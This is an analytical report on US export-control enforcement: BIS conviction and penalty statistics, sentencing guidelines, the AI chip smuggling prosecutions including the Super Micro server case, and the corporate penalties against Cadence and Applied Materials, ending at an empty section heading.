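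These figures don't fit well with the House committee testimony of the head of BIS, who called penalties for export violations before the Trump administration "anemic" (Kessler 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*). The description is fair for 2024, when BIS imposed about $10 million in administrative penalties and its criminal cases brought in about $6 million. But 2023 had two more convictions than 2025 and $303 million in civil penalties, nearly three times the 2025 figure. Almost all of the $303 million came from one settlement, with the disk-drive maker Seagate over sales to Huawei. Prison time did rise by half between 2023 and 2025.

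Indictments also rose by 45 per cent, from 112 in calendar year 2024 to 162 in 2025, according to BIS. BIS does not explain whether it counts an indictment that names three people once or three times.

In February 2023 the Commerce and Justice Departments set up the Disruptive Technology Strike Force, a group of investigators and prosecutors who pursue the theft and illegal export of advanced technology. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Enforcement*, a review of 2024, the Strike Force brought 15 criminal cases that year and 26 in all since its launch. The annual report for 2025 has no newer count. These 26 are charges, not convictions, and some involve no export-control offence. In two of the first seven cases, prosecutors accused former employees of American companies of stealing confidential technology and trying to take it to China.

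### Recounting the 2025 convictions

Appendix B of the 2025 report names 63 defendants and gives their charges, sentences and a short description of each case. Two more sentences were under seal, bringing the total to 65. The table below assigns each defendant to one group based on the goods or data in BIS's description, regardless of the charge. The last column counts only defendants listed as convicted under ECRA or IEEPA, the emergency powers act.

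| What the case involved | Defendants | With an ECRA or IEEPA conviction |
|---|---|---|
| Firearms, gun parts and ammunition | 28 | 1 |
| Electronics, instruments, chip technology and technical data | 11 | 6 |
| Aircraft and aircraft parts | 8 | 3 |
| Stolen government equipment | 7 | 0 |
| Industrial machinery | 3 | 1 |
| Toxins and chemicals | 2 | 0 |
| Other | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 63 | 11 |

The "other" group consists of an illegal money-transfer business, drones for drug traffickers, stolen vehicles and unregistered pesticides.

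Some of the groupings are debatable. The technology group includes Richard Shih, who sent oxygen analysers and specialised cameras to listed Chinese organisations, but a stricter rule covering only electronics and technical data might exclude him and reduce the group to ten. A looser rule could add six people who stole or sold military optics, such as night-vision devices, that ended up in China, Hong Kong or Mexico. Technology cases are a minority under any of these rules. Only two of the 63 cases concerned semiconductors: those of Cadence, the chip-design software company, and Lin Chen, who exported chipmaking equipment.

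The figure of 11 for ECRA and IEEPA is a minimum. It leaves out Cadence, which pleaded guilty under the general conspiracy statute, and six other defendants outside the firearms group with similar convictions. These include Gal Haimovich, who sent aircraft parts to Russia, and Ray Hunt, who sent industrial equipment to Iran. If all seven conspiracies were about export controls, the total would be 18 of 63, or 29 per cent.

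Prosecutors convicted most of the gun traffickers under domestic firearms laws. Typical charges were buying a gun on someone else's behalf, dealing without a licence, or handing a gun to a shipping company without telling it what was in the box. Only Shenghua Wen, who sent firearms and ammunition to North Korea, was convicted under IEEPA. BIS controls exports of many firearms, so it has good reason to investigate such cases, but they are weak evidence of how a jury would treat someone accused of diverting servers.

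### Fines, forfeitures and prison terms

The fiscal 2025 cases produced about $84 million in criminal fines, of which Cadence owed $78.5 million, or 93 per cent. Another $5.15 million came from a single fraud case against Hansen Helicopters and John Walker. The other 60 named defendants received fines totalling about $320,000, less than a fifth of the total for 2023, when no criminal fine was close to the size of Cadence's.

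The helicopter case also accounted for $70.2 million of the $81.5 million in forfeitures, or 86 per cent. BIS describes it as a case about helicopter parts sent to the Philippines, but Walker was not convicted of an export-control offence. The charges included aircraft fraud, wire fraud, money laundering and 68 counts of employing a mechanic who had no mechanic's certificate. Walker's sentence of 405 months, nearly 34 years, was 15 per cent of the total prison time BIS reported for the year.

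Together, these two cases account for about three quarters of the $324 million in civil and criminal penalties that BIS reported for calendar year 2025. That total overstates what defendants had to pay. BIS suspended half of Cadence's $95 million civil penalty until the company paid its criminal penalty. Cadence's two penalties add up to $174 million in the BIS tables, but its combined bill was about $140 million.

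Sentences in the technology group were much lighter. Chen received four months in prison and a $5,000 fine for sending chipmaking equipment to a Chinese company on the Entity List. David Bohmerwald received two years of probation and forfeited $10,000 for sending accelerometers to Hong Kong. Accelerometers measure changes in motion and are used in missile guidance and in ordinary industry. Nikolay Goltsev, who supplied Russia with components used in drones and guided missiles, received the longest term in the group, 40 months out of a possible 20 years.

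Four of the ten individuals in the group received no prison time. If sentences of "time served" with no stated length count as zero, the median sentence was eight months for the ten and 30 months for the 28 firearms defendants. The gap could partly reflect factors other than judges regarding chips as less serious than guns. Several of the gun defendants had multiple convictions under laws with their own penalties, and a defendant who helps investigators can receive a large reduction that the BIS list would not show. Still, someone who studied these outcomes would not expect a long prison term for a first technology offence.

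### What the sentencing data add

The US Sentencing Commission, which writes the guidelines that federal judges consult, collects data on everyone sentenced for a serious federal crime. The two most relevant guidelines here are 2M5.1, which covers evasion of export controls and certain financial dealings with countries that support terrorism, and 2M5.2, which covers unlicensed arms exports.

The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *National Defense Offenses* for fiscal 2025 reports an average sentence of 23 months in the export-control group, which had about 18 people, and 24 months in the arms group, which had about 169. In the Commission's fiscal 2024 figures, the export-control group had about 14 people and an average of 16 months. With so few people, one or two long sentences could explain the whole increase.

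The U.S. Sentencing Commission's groups do not match the BIS list. According to its *2025 Sourcebook of Federal Sentencing Statistics*, the commission classifies each case by the guideline the judge applied, so an export case that ended in a money-laundering conviction can appear under money laundering. The arms group also includes cases in which BIS had no part. Many of these probably involved guns bound for Mexico, since southern Texas and Arizona had the most national defence cases in fiscal 2024.

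The commission's broader total for "national defense offenses" is even less useful as a measure of export enforcement. It doubled in a year, from 255 to 517, while the average sentence fell from 53 months to 21, probably mainly because of new border cases. In April 2025 the government designated parts of the Mexican border as National Defense Areas, and prosecutors began convicting some people who crossed there of violating a military-security law that the commission puts in this category.

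Sentencing guideline 2M5.1 has two starting offence levels. In 2024, the level was 26 if the defendant had evaded "national security controls" or controls on nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, or had dealt financially with a country that supports terrorism. Otherwise it was 14. For a first offender, level 26 means 63 to 78 months in prison and level 14 means 15 to 21 months, before any credit for pleading guilty. The guideline doesn't adjust the level for the value or quantity of the goods, so a single sensor and a warehouse full of servers start at the same level if the same type of control applies. Judges can consider the degree of danger to security when choosing a sentence within the range.

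In 2023 the Justice Department and BIS asked the commission to broaden the wording to "controls relating to national security". They worried that some judges would apply the higher level only to goods that the Commerce Control List marks as restricted for national security reasons, and not to those restricted for other reasons, such as regional stability. In *Statement of Deirdre von Dornum on Proposal 5*, von Dornum (2024) argued on behalf of federal public defenders that the narrow reading was correct because Congress had deliberately separated national security controls from foreign policy controls in a 1979 law, with different procedures for each. She also argued that the Justice Department had relied on a single case to show a problem.

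In October 2024 the Ninth Circuit ruled on a similar dispute in the case of Yi-Chi Shih, an engineer convicted over high-frequency chips (not the Richard Shih in the BIS list). He argued that the government controlled the chips for foreign policy reasons, which would have meant level 14. The court applied level 26 because the control-list entries listed national security as a reason, according to Justia's *USA v. Shih* (2024).

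That reasoning may not settle the matter for AI chips, because their main entry on the control list gives regional stability as the reason for control. A defendant could argue that the Shih ruling doesn't apply and ask for the lower level. Prosecutors would have a strong reply, since BIS has justified the chip rules on national security grounds from the start. Still, the two levels differ by about four years, so defence lawyers have good reason to raise the point.

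### Declined and failed prosecutions

Export defendants who come to court are probably convicted most of the time, since most defendants in the federal system as a whole plead guilty and few win at trial. There is no good basis for a more exact figure. The BIS report for 2025 does not state how many cases the agency referred to prosecutors, how many of those the prosecutors declined, or how many defendants won a dismissal or an acquittal. The Justice Department does not appear to publish a separate series for export cases, and the Sentencing Commission's data cover only defendants who were sentenced.

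Courts can overturn guilty verdicts in export cases. The First Circuit threw out two of Zhen Zhou Wu's counts, and the D.C. Circuit set aside every conviction in *Burden*. A jury found Yi-Chi Shih guilty of an IEEPA violation, among other crimes, but the trial judge overturned the IEEPA verdict and sentenced him to 63 months on the remaining counts, above the guideline range of 46 to 57 months. The Ninth Circuit reinstated the IEEPA conviction in 2023 and sent the case back for a new sentence, according to a later ruling published by FindLaw. Whether a conviction rate includes that verdict therefore depends on when the rate was calculated.

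Cases that prosecutors decline are harder to find than cases they lose, because there is usually no public record of the decision. Other cases may stall because investigators lack time. Agents were each handling an average of 26 cases and 19 leads, far more than agents at comparable agencies, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025). An agency asking for money has a motive to stress its workload, but 26 open cases would be a heavy load for any agent when the evidence may be spread across several countries.

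BIS has since asked Congress for 290 more enforcement agents and 57 more positions to generate leads and prosecute cases, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*. If Congress funds the positions, convictions will probably rise even if smuggling does not.

### Why none of the ratios is a conviction rate

The 65 convictions in fiscal 2025 equal 40 per cent of the year's indictments, 14 per cent of its warning letters and 3.5 per cent of its end-use checks. None of these percentages is a conviction rate, which would require following one group of defendants from charge to outcome and counting how many were convicted.

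Indictments come closest to a usable denominator for a conviction rate, but the indictment and conviction totals cover different periods and, in many cases, different people. When indictments are rising quickly, as they were in 2025, dividing a year's convictions by the same year's indictments makes prosecutors look less successful than they are.

A warning letter is a separate outcome rather than an earlier stage that every case passes through. BIS sent 517 in 2022, 515 in 2023 and 455 in 2025, but these figures don't show how many recipients a prosecutor would have wanted to charge.

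The administrative total is even less suitable, because it counts some convictions a second time. Of the 53 actions in fiscal 2025, 29 were denial orders against people already convicted in court, mostly for smuggling guns or ammunition. Another 13 were temporary denial orders, and 11 of these renewed or amended earlier orders, nearly all against Russian airlines. The remaining 11 were settlements over alleged violations, and all but one included a fine. Cadence's settlement accounted for 88 per cent of the $108 million in civil penalties.

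This also explains most of the apparent drop from 147 administrative actions in 2023 to 53 in 2025. In 2023, BIS issued 102 denial orders after convictions and 35 new or renewed temporary orders. If BIS counted these orders the same way in both years, only about ten of the 147 actions in 2023 were settlements or other contested cases, roughly the same number as in 2025.

End-use checks have little direct connection to convictions, and many find nothing wrong. In both 2022 and 2023, a quarter of them led to further action, which would be about 380 checks in 2023. That action could be a licence denial, a listing or a referral to investigators, and BIS does not say how many were referrals. A check on a foreign buyer would not have uncovered most of the gun cases that dominate the conviction list.

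BIS also detained 705 shipments at the ports and seized 232 in fiscal 2025, up from 93 seizures in 2022. One defendant may be responsible for many seized shipments, and a seizure may not lead to any charge.

### Why sentences come years after the exports

BIS lists convictions by date of sentencing. Its review of 2024 mentions a guilty plea by a Chinese citizen who had exported a chipmaking machine to a listed company. This was evidently Chen, whose case appears in the list for fiscal 2025 because the judge passed sentence in February 2025.

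Chen was convicted under IEEPA, but ECRA has covered this sort of shipment since August 2018, so the equipment probably left the United States before then. If so, at least six years passed between the crime and the sentence.

Such delays have several causes. BIS may not learn of a diversion until long after the goods have arrived, and agents then need bank and shipping records from countries that may be slow to help. Defendants abroad have to be found and extradited. Judges often postpone sentencing for someone who has agreed to testify against others, so the first person to plead guilty can be among the last sentenced.

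The United States greatly expanded its export restrictions after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. In fiscal 2023, BIS helped prosecutors charge 16 people over exports to Russia, but judges sentenced only two people and two organisations in such cases. The fiscal 2025 list has ten defendants in cases about goods sent to Russia, including five in the technology group. The AI chip controls began in October 2022, eight months after the invasion, and BIS and prosecutors did not at first treat chip smuggling as urgently as exports to Russia, so it is unsurprising that no AI chip defendant appears among the people sentenced by September 2025.

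## What has happened in the AI chip cases?

Since August 2025, federal prosecutors have charged 17 defendants in six investigations into AI chip smuggling. At least four have been convicted, and the only confirmed prison sentence is a year and a day. The largest case, over server orders worth about $2.5 billion, goes to trial in March 2027.

The count of 17 comes from a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice Departments on 16 November 2026, as reported in The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026). It matches the cases below if it includes the Houston company Hao Global.

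| Defendants and court | Charged | Chips and alleged value | Charges | Latest confirmed stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang of ALX Solutions (Los Angeles) | August 2025 | High-end AI chips; tens of millions of dollars | ECRA violation | One of them, almost certainly, got a year and a day in June 2026 |
| Alan Hao Hsu and Hao Global (Houston) | Pleas entered October 2025 | H100 and H200; at least $160 million | Smuggling and unlawful export | Pleaded guilty; Hsu's sentence unconfirmed |
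| Benlin Yuan and Fanyue Gong (Houston) | November and December 2025 | Nvidia chips; no separate value given | Yuan: ECRA conspiracy. Gong: conspiracy to smuggle | In custody, December 2025 |
| Hon Ning Ho, Brian Raymond, Cham Li and Jing Chen (Tampa) | November 2025 | 400 A100s exported; H100 and H200 shipments stopped; $3.89 million received from China | ECRA conspiracy and violations, smuggling, money laundering | Arrested, November 2025 |
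| Yih-Shyan Liaw, Ruei-Tsang Chang and Ting-Wei Sun (New York) | March 2026 | B200, H100 and H200; $2.5 billion in orders | Conspiracies to violate ECRA, smuggle and defraud the United States | Sun pleaded guilty, sentencing September 2027; Liaw denies the charges, trial March 2027; Chang has not appeared |
| Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English (Atlanta) | March 2026 | Servers with controlled chips; main order $170 million, never shipped | Conspiracy to smuggle and to violate export controls | In custody or surrendered, March 2026 |
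| Greg Lui (Los Angeles) | September 2026 | A100 and H100; more than $300 million | ECRA conspiracy, smuggling, money laundering conspiracy | Arrested, October 2026 |

There have been at least four convictions. There could be more, because pleas can be sealed, as Hsu's was for about two months, and some of the defendants arrested in 2025 and early 2026 may have pleaded guilty since.

### The convictions so far

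Alan Hao Hsu, who ran Hao Global from the Houston area, pleaded guilty along with the company on 10 October 2025. According to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, he and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025, using false shipping papers. They received more than $50 million in wire transfers from China. CyberScoop reported that there were more than 7,000 chips, which works out at roughly $23,000 each.

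Click2Houston (2025) called the plea the first case of its kind. That can only mean the first conviction, because agents had already arrested Geng and Yang in August. The judge was due to sentence Hsu on 18 February 2026, but the sentence remains unconfirmed. Courts often postpone these hearings while related defendants await trial.

The confirmed sentence came on 12 June 2026, when a federal judge in California gave a Chinese national a year and a day for conspiring to export AI chips to China (Clough, 2026). The defendant was almost certainly Geng or Yang, though which one is unconfirmed. Los Angeles prosecutors announced the sentence, and their only other AI chip case in the official count is against Lui, who was not arrested until October. Prosecutors had first charged both Geng and Yang with violating ECRA directly, so a conspiracy conviction ten months later suggests a negotiated plea.

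Sun's conviction, the most recent, is part of the New York server case.

### The $2.5 billion server case

A grand jury indicted Liaw, Chang and Sun on 17 March 2026, and the court unsealed the charges two days later, according to Nonproarchive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Liaw was a co-founder, director and senior vice president of Super Micro, a Californian server maker that is not a defendant. Chang was a manager in its Taiwan office. Sun was an outside broker, whom prosecutors call a "fixer".

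The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China and directed executives at a Southeast Asian firm, which prosecutors call Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States, sent them to its facilities in Taiwan and then delivered them to Company-1. Company-1 allegedly disguised the shipments and sent them on to China without a licence. The defendants and Company-1 allegedly gave Super Micro false records naming Company-1 as the end user.

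Prosecutors allege that Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. Press reports often treat the whole $2.5 billion as the value of the diverted servers, but the prosecutors' announcement gives no total for diversions in the rest of the period. According to the announcement, the $510 million worth of servers were assembled in the United States, so the smuggling statute can apply to them.

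Much of the published evidence concerns what happened after the servers were gone. Super Micro audited Company-1's stock in August 2025, and the Commerce Department later inspected it. Prosecutors allege that the defendants had filled the storage sites with thousands of non-working replicas. Surveillance cameras at a warehouse recorded Sun and another broker preparing some of the replicas for the government inspection. According to the indictment, as reported by The Indian Express, Sun also lied to a Commerce officer during that inspection.

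Prosecutors also have encrypted messages in which the defendants, Company-1's executives and the brokers allegedly discussed how many servers to order, where in China to send them, and how to hide the plan from Super Micro's compliance staff and the US authorities. The announcement does not explain how agents obtained the messages or the camera footage.

Concealment is evidence of wilfulness because people seldom go to such trouble to hide something they believe is legal. But the concealment has to relate to American export law, which was the difficulty in *Burden*, the gun-parts case. Someone in Liaw's position could claim that he was only hiding a breach of company policy from his employer. That claim would not explain a false display for a Commerce Department inspector, whose job was to check compliance with American export rules.

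The published evidence is less direct against Liaw than against Sun. The footage shows Sun, and it is evidence of what people knew in late 2025, months after the alleged shipments. Messages from the time of the orders would show what they knew then. Business Standard's *US charges Super Micro co-founder with smuggling AI chips to China* quotes one from January 2025, in which Liaw allegedly urged a Company-1 executive to speed up deliveries before 13 May. The since-abandoned AI Diffusion Rule was due to impose a licence requirement for Southeast Asia in mid-May.

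The message suggests that Liaw was keeping close track of the export rules. However, shipping goods early to beat a new rule is legal, and an honest customer in Malaysia would have had the same reason to hurry. Messages about Chinese delivery addresses would be far more damaging if prosecutors can show that Liaw wrote or read them.

Sun first pleaded not guilty, but on 8 October 2026, under a deal with prosecutors, he admitted conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. The obstruction count was not among the charges announced in March. Constantin (2026) reported in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that the judge will sentence him in September 2027, six months after Liaw's trial. That timing would suit a defendant who is going to testify, but neither side has announced that Sun will. His plea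 establishes his own guilt, and a jury is not allowed to treat it as proof of Liaw's.

Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is free on a $5 million bond, according to Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro co-founder pleads not guilty to smuggling billions of dollars*. His trial was due to start on 2 November 2026. At a hearing on 10 June, his lawyer disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena and argued that the company's response could include documents that would help the defence. *Supermicro co-founder's US trial delayed after company receives subpoena* (Rubenfeld, 2026) reported that the judge moved the trial to March 2027. Fortune (2026) gave the same date and reason in August.

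### How investigators built the other cases

The Justice Department seldom discloses what first made investigators suspicious. Its announcements mostly describe evidence that they gathered later.

The Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint* describes at least 21 shipments from ALX to freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia. None of the supposed customers had paid for anything. The money came from companies in Hong Kong and China, including a single payment of $1 million in January 2024. These business records suggested a diversion. Agents then searched the office and seized the phones of the defendants, Geng and Yang. The phones allegedly held messages about sending chips through Malaysia to evade US law, which were evidence of what the defendants knew.

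Payment records would be less revealing in Lui's case, because much of the money came from the declared destination. Lui's company, Earthmade Computer, received more than $176 million in 2024 from two Malaysian shipping companies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man’s smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China*. For one order of 27 servers with H100 chips, priced at about $7.6 million, prosecutors have a packing list showing delivery to Kuala Lumpur and an email in which an alleged conspirator told a Malaysian official that all 27 had gone to China. An FBI official alleges in the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) that Lui sold to the Chinese government.

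Agents stopped some of the shipments in Houston and Tampa. In the Houston investigation, Operation Gatekeeper, the authorities seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash. Prosecutors allege that Yuan, who ran the American subsidiary of a Chinese IT company, joined discussions about what false story to tell officials to recover one of the detained shipments. Gong allegedly had workers disguise chips in American warehouses before export. Neither man had admitted anything when the department announced the charges.

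The Tampa defendants allegedly bought chips through Janford Realtor, a company that never handled any property. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) lists four planned exports through Malaysia and Thailand. Two of them took 400 A100 chips to China between October 2024 and January 2025. Agents stopped the other two, which involved ten supercomputers with H100 chips and a batch of 50 H200s. Raymond allegedly supplied chips through his electronics business in Alabama.

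The government has published a fuller timeline for Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that it has not charged after about two years of investigation. The Commerce Department opened the investigation in 2024 after its own monitoring picked up suspicious activity. It asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, then inspected Megaspeed's premises with Singaporean officers in June and interviewed the chief executive. The Justice Department later took the lead. In December, McGreevy, Gibson and Spunt (2026) reported in *DOJ serves Nvidia subpoenas related to alleged Chinese spy's data center company* that prosecutors had subpoenaed Nvidia, which a source said was not a target.

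### Deals that failed

Only the Atlanta case rests entirely on failed deals. According to the Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*, Zheng, Kelly and English planned to buy servers in the name of Thai companies and send them to China. In October 2023, English ordered 750 servers, 600 of them with controlled chips, from a California seller for about $170 million. He certified in writing that the servers were not going to China, and in January 2024 he paid more than $20 million towards the order.

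The order collapsed after English asked the seller to add Zheng and Kelly to an email discussion about compliance. The seller noticed that Zheng's company was based in China and that nobody from the Thai buyer was copied in. The chip manufacturer then tried and failed to verify the end user. A second order, for 500 servers in the name of another Thai company, failed later in 2024. Prosecutors filed their complaints in March 2026, nearly two years after English placed it.

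The evidence of knowledge looks stronger here than in some cases where the chips reached China. In March 2024, Kelly drafted a message to potential partners that mentioned customers in China and called China a banned country. Zheng allegedly told him to remove the reference to China because it would alert the US government to an embargo violation. When Kelly replied that he had told other people much the same thing, Zheng wrote, "We just talk about it, no one can hold it as evidence". Messages like these can be enough to prove a conspiracy.

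In the Tampa case, agents stopped two of the four alleged shipments. The $160 million in Hsu's case includes both completed and attempted exports. In the ALX, Lui and New York cases, prosecutors allege that the shipments reached China.

### Charges, pleas and sentences

Prosecutors have used the export-control offence much more often in these cases than in BIS's ordinary cases. At least 14 of the 17 defendants have faced a charge of violating ECRA or conspiring to do so, whereas at most 18 of the 63 people and companies on the BIS list for fiscal 2025 had export-control convictions. Charges and convictions are not strictly comparable, because prosecutors can drop an ECRA charge in a plea bargain.

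The department described Hsu's plea as covering "smuggling and unlawful export activities" and gave a maximum sentence of ten years, which is the limit for smuggling, not for an ECRA violation. Sun admitted an export-control conspiracy and three other counts. The Los Angeles defendant was guilty of conspiring to export chips unlawfully, under either ECRA or the general conspiracy statute. Hsu, Hao Global and Sun all pleaded guilty, and the Los Angeles defendant probably did too, so no jury has yet tested the evidence behind these four convictions.

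A year and a day is about 5 per cent of the ECRA maximum and 20 per cent of the maximum for general conspiracy. Judges often add the extra day because federal prisoners can earn time off for good conduct only on terms longer than a year. With full credit, the defendant would serve about ten months. The sentence is a little above the eight-month median for individuals in technology cases on the BIS list for fiscal 2025.

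It also fits level 14, the lower of the two starting levels in the export-control guideline. A first offender who gets credit for a guilty plea and no other adjustment has a range of about 10 to 16 months starting at level 14, and 46 to 57 months starting at level 26. The judge either used the lower level or went far below the range for the higher one, perhaps because the defendant had helped investigators. If judges regularly use level 14 for AI chips, most first offenders will get short sentences however many chips they ship.

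Defendants in these cases are likely to receive far shorter sentences than the maximums in official announcements. Ho faces 18 counts with maximum sentences that add up to 330 years, but federal judges usually let most sentences for related counts run at the same time.

### What the H200 decision changes

On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200 chips to China, with the government taking 25 per cent of the revenue. The Justice Department made Operation Gatekeeper public the same day, as The Wire China noted. The Texas prosecutors' version of the announcement, *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*, said that exports of the H100 and H200 to China were "strictly prohibited". That was already an overstatement, since the rules required a licence that the government would normally refuse.

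The decision affects Hsu, whose plea covered H200s, and the Tampa and New York defendants, whose charges include H200s. It is unlikely to give any of them a complete defence, because an exporter still needs a licence to send an H200 to China and they allegedly exported without one. The exports that prosecutors have described in detail also came before the announcement, so these defendants cannot say they relied on it.

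Even abolishing the licence requirement would probably not have ended the prosecutions. In *United States v. Hark* (1944), the Supreme Court let prosecutors pursue breaches of a wartime price regulation that officials had revoked before the indictment. The same reasoning should apply to an export rule, because liability depends on whether the rule was in force when the defendant acted.

The change could matter more at sentencing. Judges can consider how much an offence threatened national security, and a defence lawyer can point out that the government now approves some sales of the same chip to the same country. Prosecutors can reply that approved sales come with safeguards that the smugglers avoided. That reply seems strong if the buyer was unknown or connected to the Chinese government, but it is weaker if the chips went to an ordinary company that could have obtained them legally a year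 later.

It is unconfirmed whether any court has ruled on the effect of the change. Hsu pleaded guilty two months before the announcement, so a judge could have considered the change as early as his sentencing. Liaw's lawyers could raise it in March 2027, but it would only partly help them because the New York indictment also covers the B200, a Blackwell chip.

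## Why are companies usually fined and not prosecuted?

A company that breaks US export rules usually pays a fine to BIS because BIS can often impose one without proving that anyone acted wilfully. Prosecutors have to prove wilfulness beyond reasonable doubt, and they often decline to charge companies that report themselves. BIS's two largest stand-alone penalties, about $300 million against Seagate in 2023 and $252.5 million against Applied Materials in 2026, both came without a conviction. Cadence, which pleaded guilty in 2025, is the most prominent recent exception.

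### When a company is guilty of an employee's crime

The Supreme Court approved criminal liability for companies in *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909). A company is guilty if an employee of any rank commits a crime within the scope of the job and at least partly to benefit the employer. A salesman who wilfully ships servers to a banned customer can make his employer guilty, even if he mainly wanted the commission.

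A policy against the conduct is not in itself a defence. In *United States v. Ionia Management* (2009), the Second Circuit upheld a shipping company's conviction after a crew dumped oily waste at sea and falsified the records. The court held that prosecutors did not have to prove that the company had lacked an effective compliance programme.

Prosecutors still need a guilty employee, who can be hard to find in a large firm. One person may know where a server is going while another knows the export rules. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a case about unreported cash withdrawals, the First Circuit let a jury combine what different employees knew. Courts have been more reluctant to find that a company had guilty intent when no single employee did.

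The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can often avoid this problem because many of its penalties are strict liability. Three of the 61 violations in its *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems* concern software that Huawei, the Chinese chipmaker SMIC and the Russian chipmaker Mikron downloaded after they were added to the Entity List. The customers could not use most of the software because Cadence had not sent them the keys to unlock it. BIS blamed gaps in Cadence's systems and did not allege that anyone at Cadence knew, so a prosecutor would have had little basis for criminal charges over these downloads.

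### Cadence's guilty plea

Between 2015 and 2020, Cadence's Chinese subsidiary supplied chip-design hardware and software to the National University of Defense Technology, which answers to China's Central Military Commission. BIS had put the university on the Entity List in February 2015 for using American components in supercomputers that BIS believed could simulate nuclear explosions. The Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2025) counts 56 exports worth $45.3 million. Ten hardware sales made up nearly half the value, and the rest was software, chip designs and loaned hardware. The tools were under fairly light controls and needed a licence because of the buyer.

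Cadence recorded the buyer as Central South CAD Center, or CSCC, at 54 Beiya Road in Changsha. That address does not exist, but 54 Deya Road is on the university's campus. Cadence's technicians installed equipment on the campus, and its sales staff emailed software keys to university addresses.

The evidence of wilfulness was unusually strong. On the day BIS listed the university, Cadence's export control officer emailed staff to say that any sales to it would need licences. Three months later, the head of sales in China told colleagues to use the name CSCC in English and the university's name only in Chinese characters, because "the subject [was] too sensitive". In 2019 a manager had a weekly report reissued without its reference to the Chinese army. Commissions that may have come from this customer made up almost half of one salesperson's pay in 2020.

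A parent company is not normally guilty just because it owns the offender, and Anti-Corruption Report's *Cadence's $140M Settlement Recalibrates Subsidiary Export Control Risks* suggested that some might find it aggressive to pursue Cadence for its Chinese subsidiary's actions. But Cadence's own management had added to the problem. Its American legal team discovered CSCC's link to the university in 2020 and closed CSCC's account that September. The head of CSCC then complained in a message that reached several senior executives, describing CSCC as "effectively" the same as Phytium, a Chinese chip designer. Cadence obtained a written assurance from Phytium about military use and agreed to transfer CSCC's contracts to Phytium. Phytium was not yet on the Entity List, but the rules also forbid transferring items that a company knows were exported illegally.

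The maximum criminal fine was twice the gain from the offence. The two sides put the gain at $45.3 million, doubled it and took off 20 per cent for cooperation and reforms. BIS set its own penalty at slightly more than twice the value of the exports. Each agency then credited part of what Cadence paid the other, according to the Department of Justice's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million*. The table shows the resulting amounts in rounded figures and excludes the suspended half of the BIS penalty from the amount payable.

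| Part of the bill | Amount set | Amount payable after credits |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal fine | $72.5 million | $47.7 million |
| Forfeited proceeds | $45.3 million | $45.3 million |
| BIS penalty | $95.3 million | $47.7 million |
| Total | $213.1 million | $140.6 million |

BIS's annual report lists the criminal fine as $78.5 million, but the plea agreement lists a lower figure, which is consistent with the announced total of about $140 million.

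Cadence also accepted three years of probation. The agreement does not protect any individual from prosecution, but the four employees whose conduct it describes all lived in Asia, three of them in China, where American agents cannot arrest them. The company was therefore the only defendant that prosecutors could easily bring to court.

### Applied Materials' fine

Applied Materials makes ion implanters, machines that fire charged atoms into silicon to change its electrical properties. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, was one of its main customers. On 25 September 2020, BIS told Applied Materials that it needed a licence to send SMIC certain equipment, including these machines, because of the risk of military use. BIS added SMIC to the Entity List that December.

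Applied Materials had been building the equipment in Massachusetts and shipping it to China. It then began sending partly built machines and the parts to finish them to its Korean subsidiary, which completed and tested the machines before shipping them to SMIC. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* lists 54 unlicensed shipments between March 2021 and June 2022 and two attempted shipments, worth $126.25 million in all.

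Some of the evidence looks bad for the company. The company knew who the buyer was and that equipment made in America needed a licence. It had been considering the Korean plan since the spring, and a managing director told staff to go into "hyper drive" on the plan the day after BIS's letter. Staff also overrode automatic blocks on shipments to SMIC.

But they did so because the company's trade specialists believed the work in Korea turned the machines into foreign products outside the US rules. They had applied the "substantial transformation" test, which comes from customs law and is not in the export regulations. BIS accepted that this was a misunderstanding. The company was also applying for licences to ship directly from Massachusetts, and the order describes no front company or false customer name.

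This would have been a difficult criminal case, since an honest mistake about the law rules out wilfulness. Prosecutors could have argued that a company would only rearrange production for a single restricted customer if it meant to evade the restriction, but it is legal to reorganise a business so that a rule no longer applies, provided the company has understood the rule. According to Particle News, Applied Materials said that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission had closed their investigations without taking action.

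The company's mistake did not reduce the fine. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) still imposed the maximum, twice the value of the goods. BIS also banned the company from exporting for three years, but suspended the ban on condition that the company paid on time and completed two audits. BIS said that the compliance staff and senior executives responsible no longer worked at the company.

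Applied Materials paid more than Cadence in total, but Cadence paid 3.1 times the value of what it had exported, compared with 2 times for Applied Materials. The forfeiture in Cadence's criminal case accounted for nearly all of the difference between these ratios.

### The policy on voluntary disclosure

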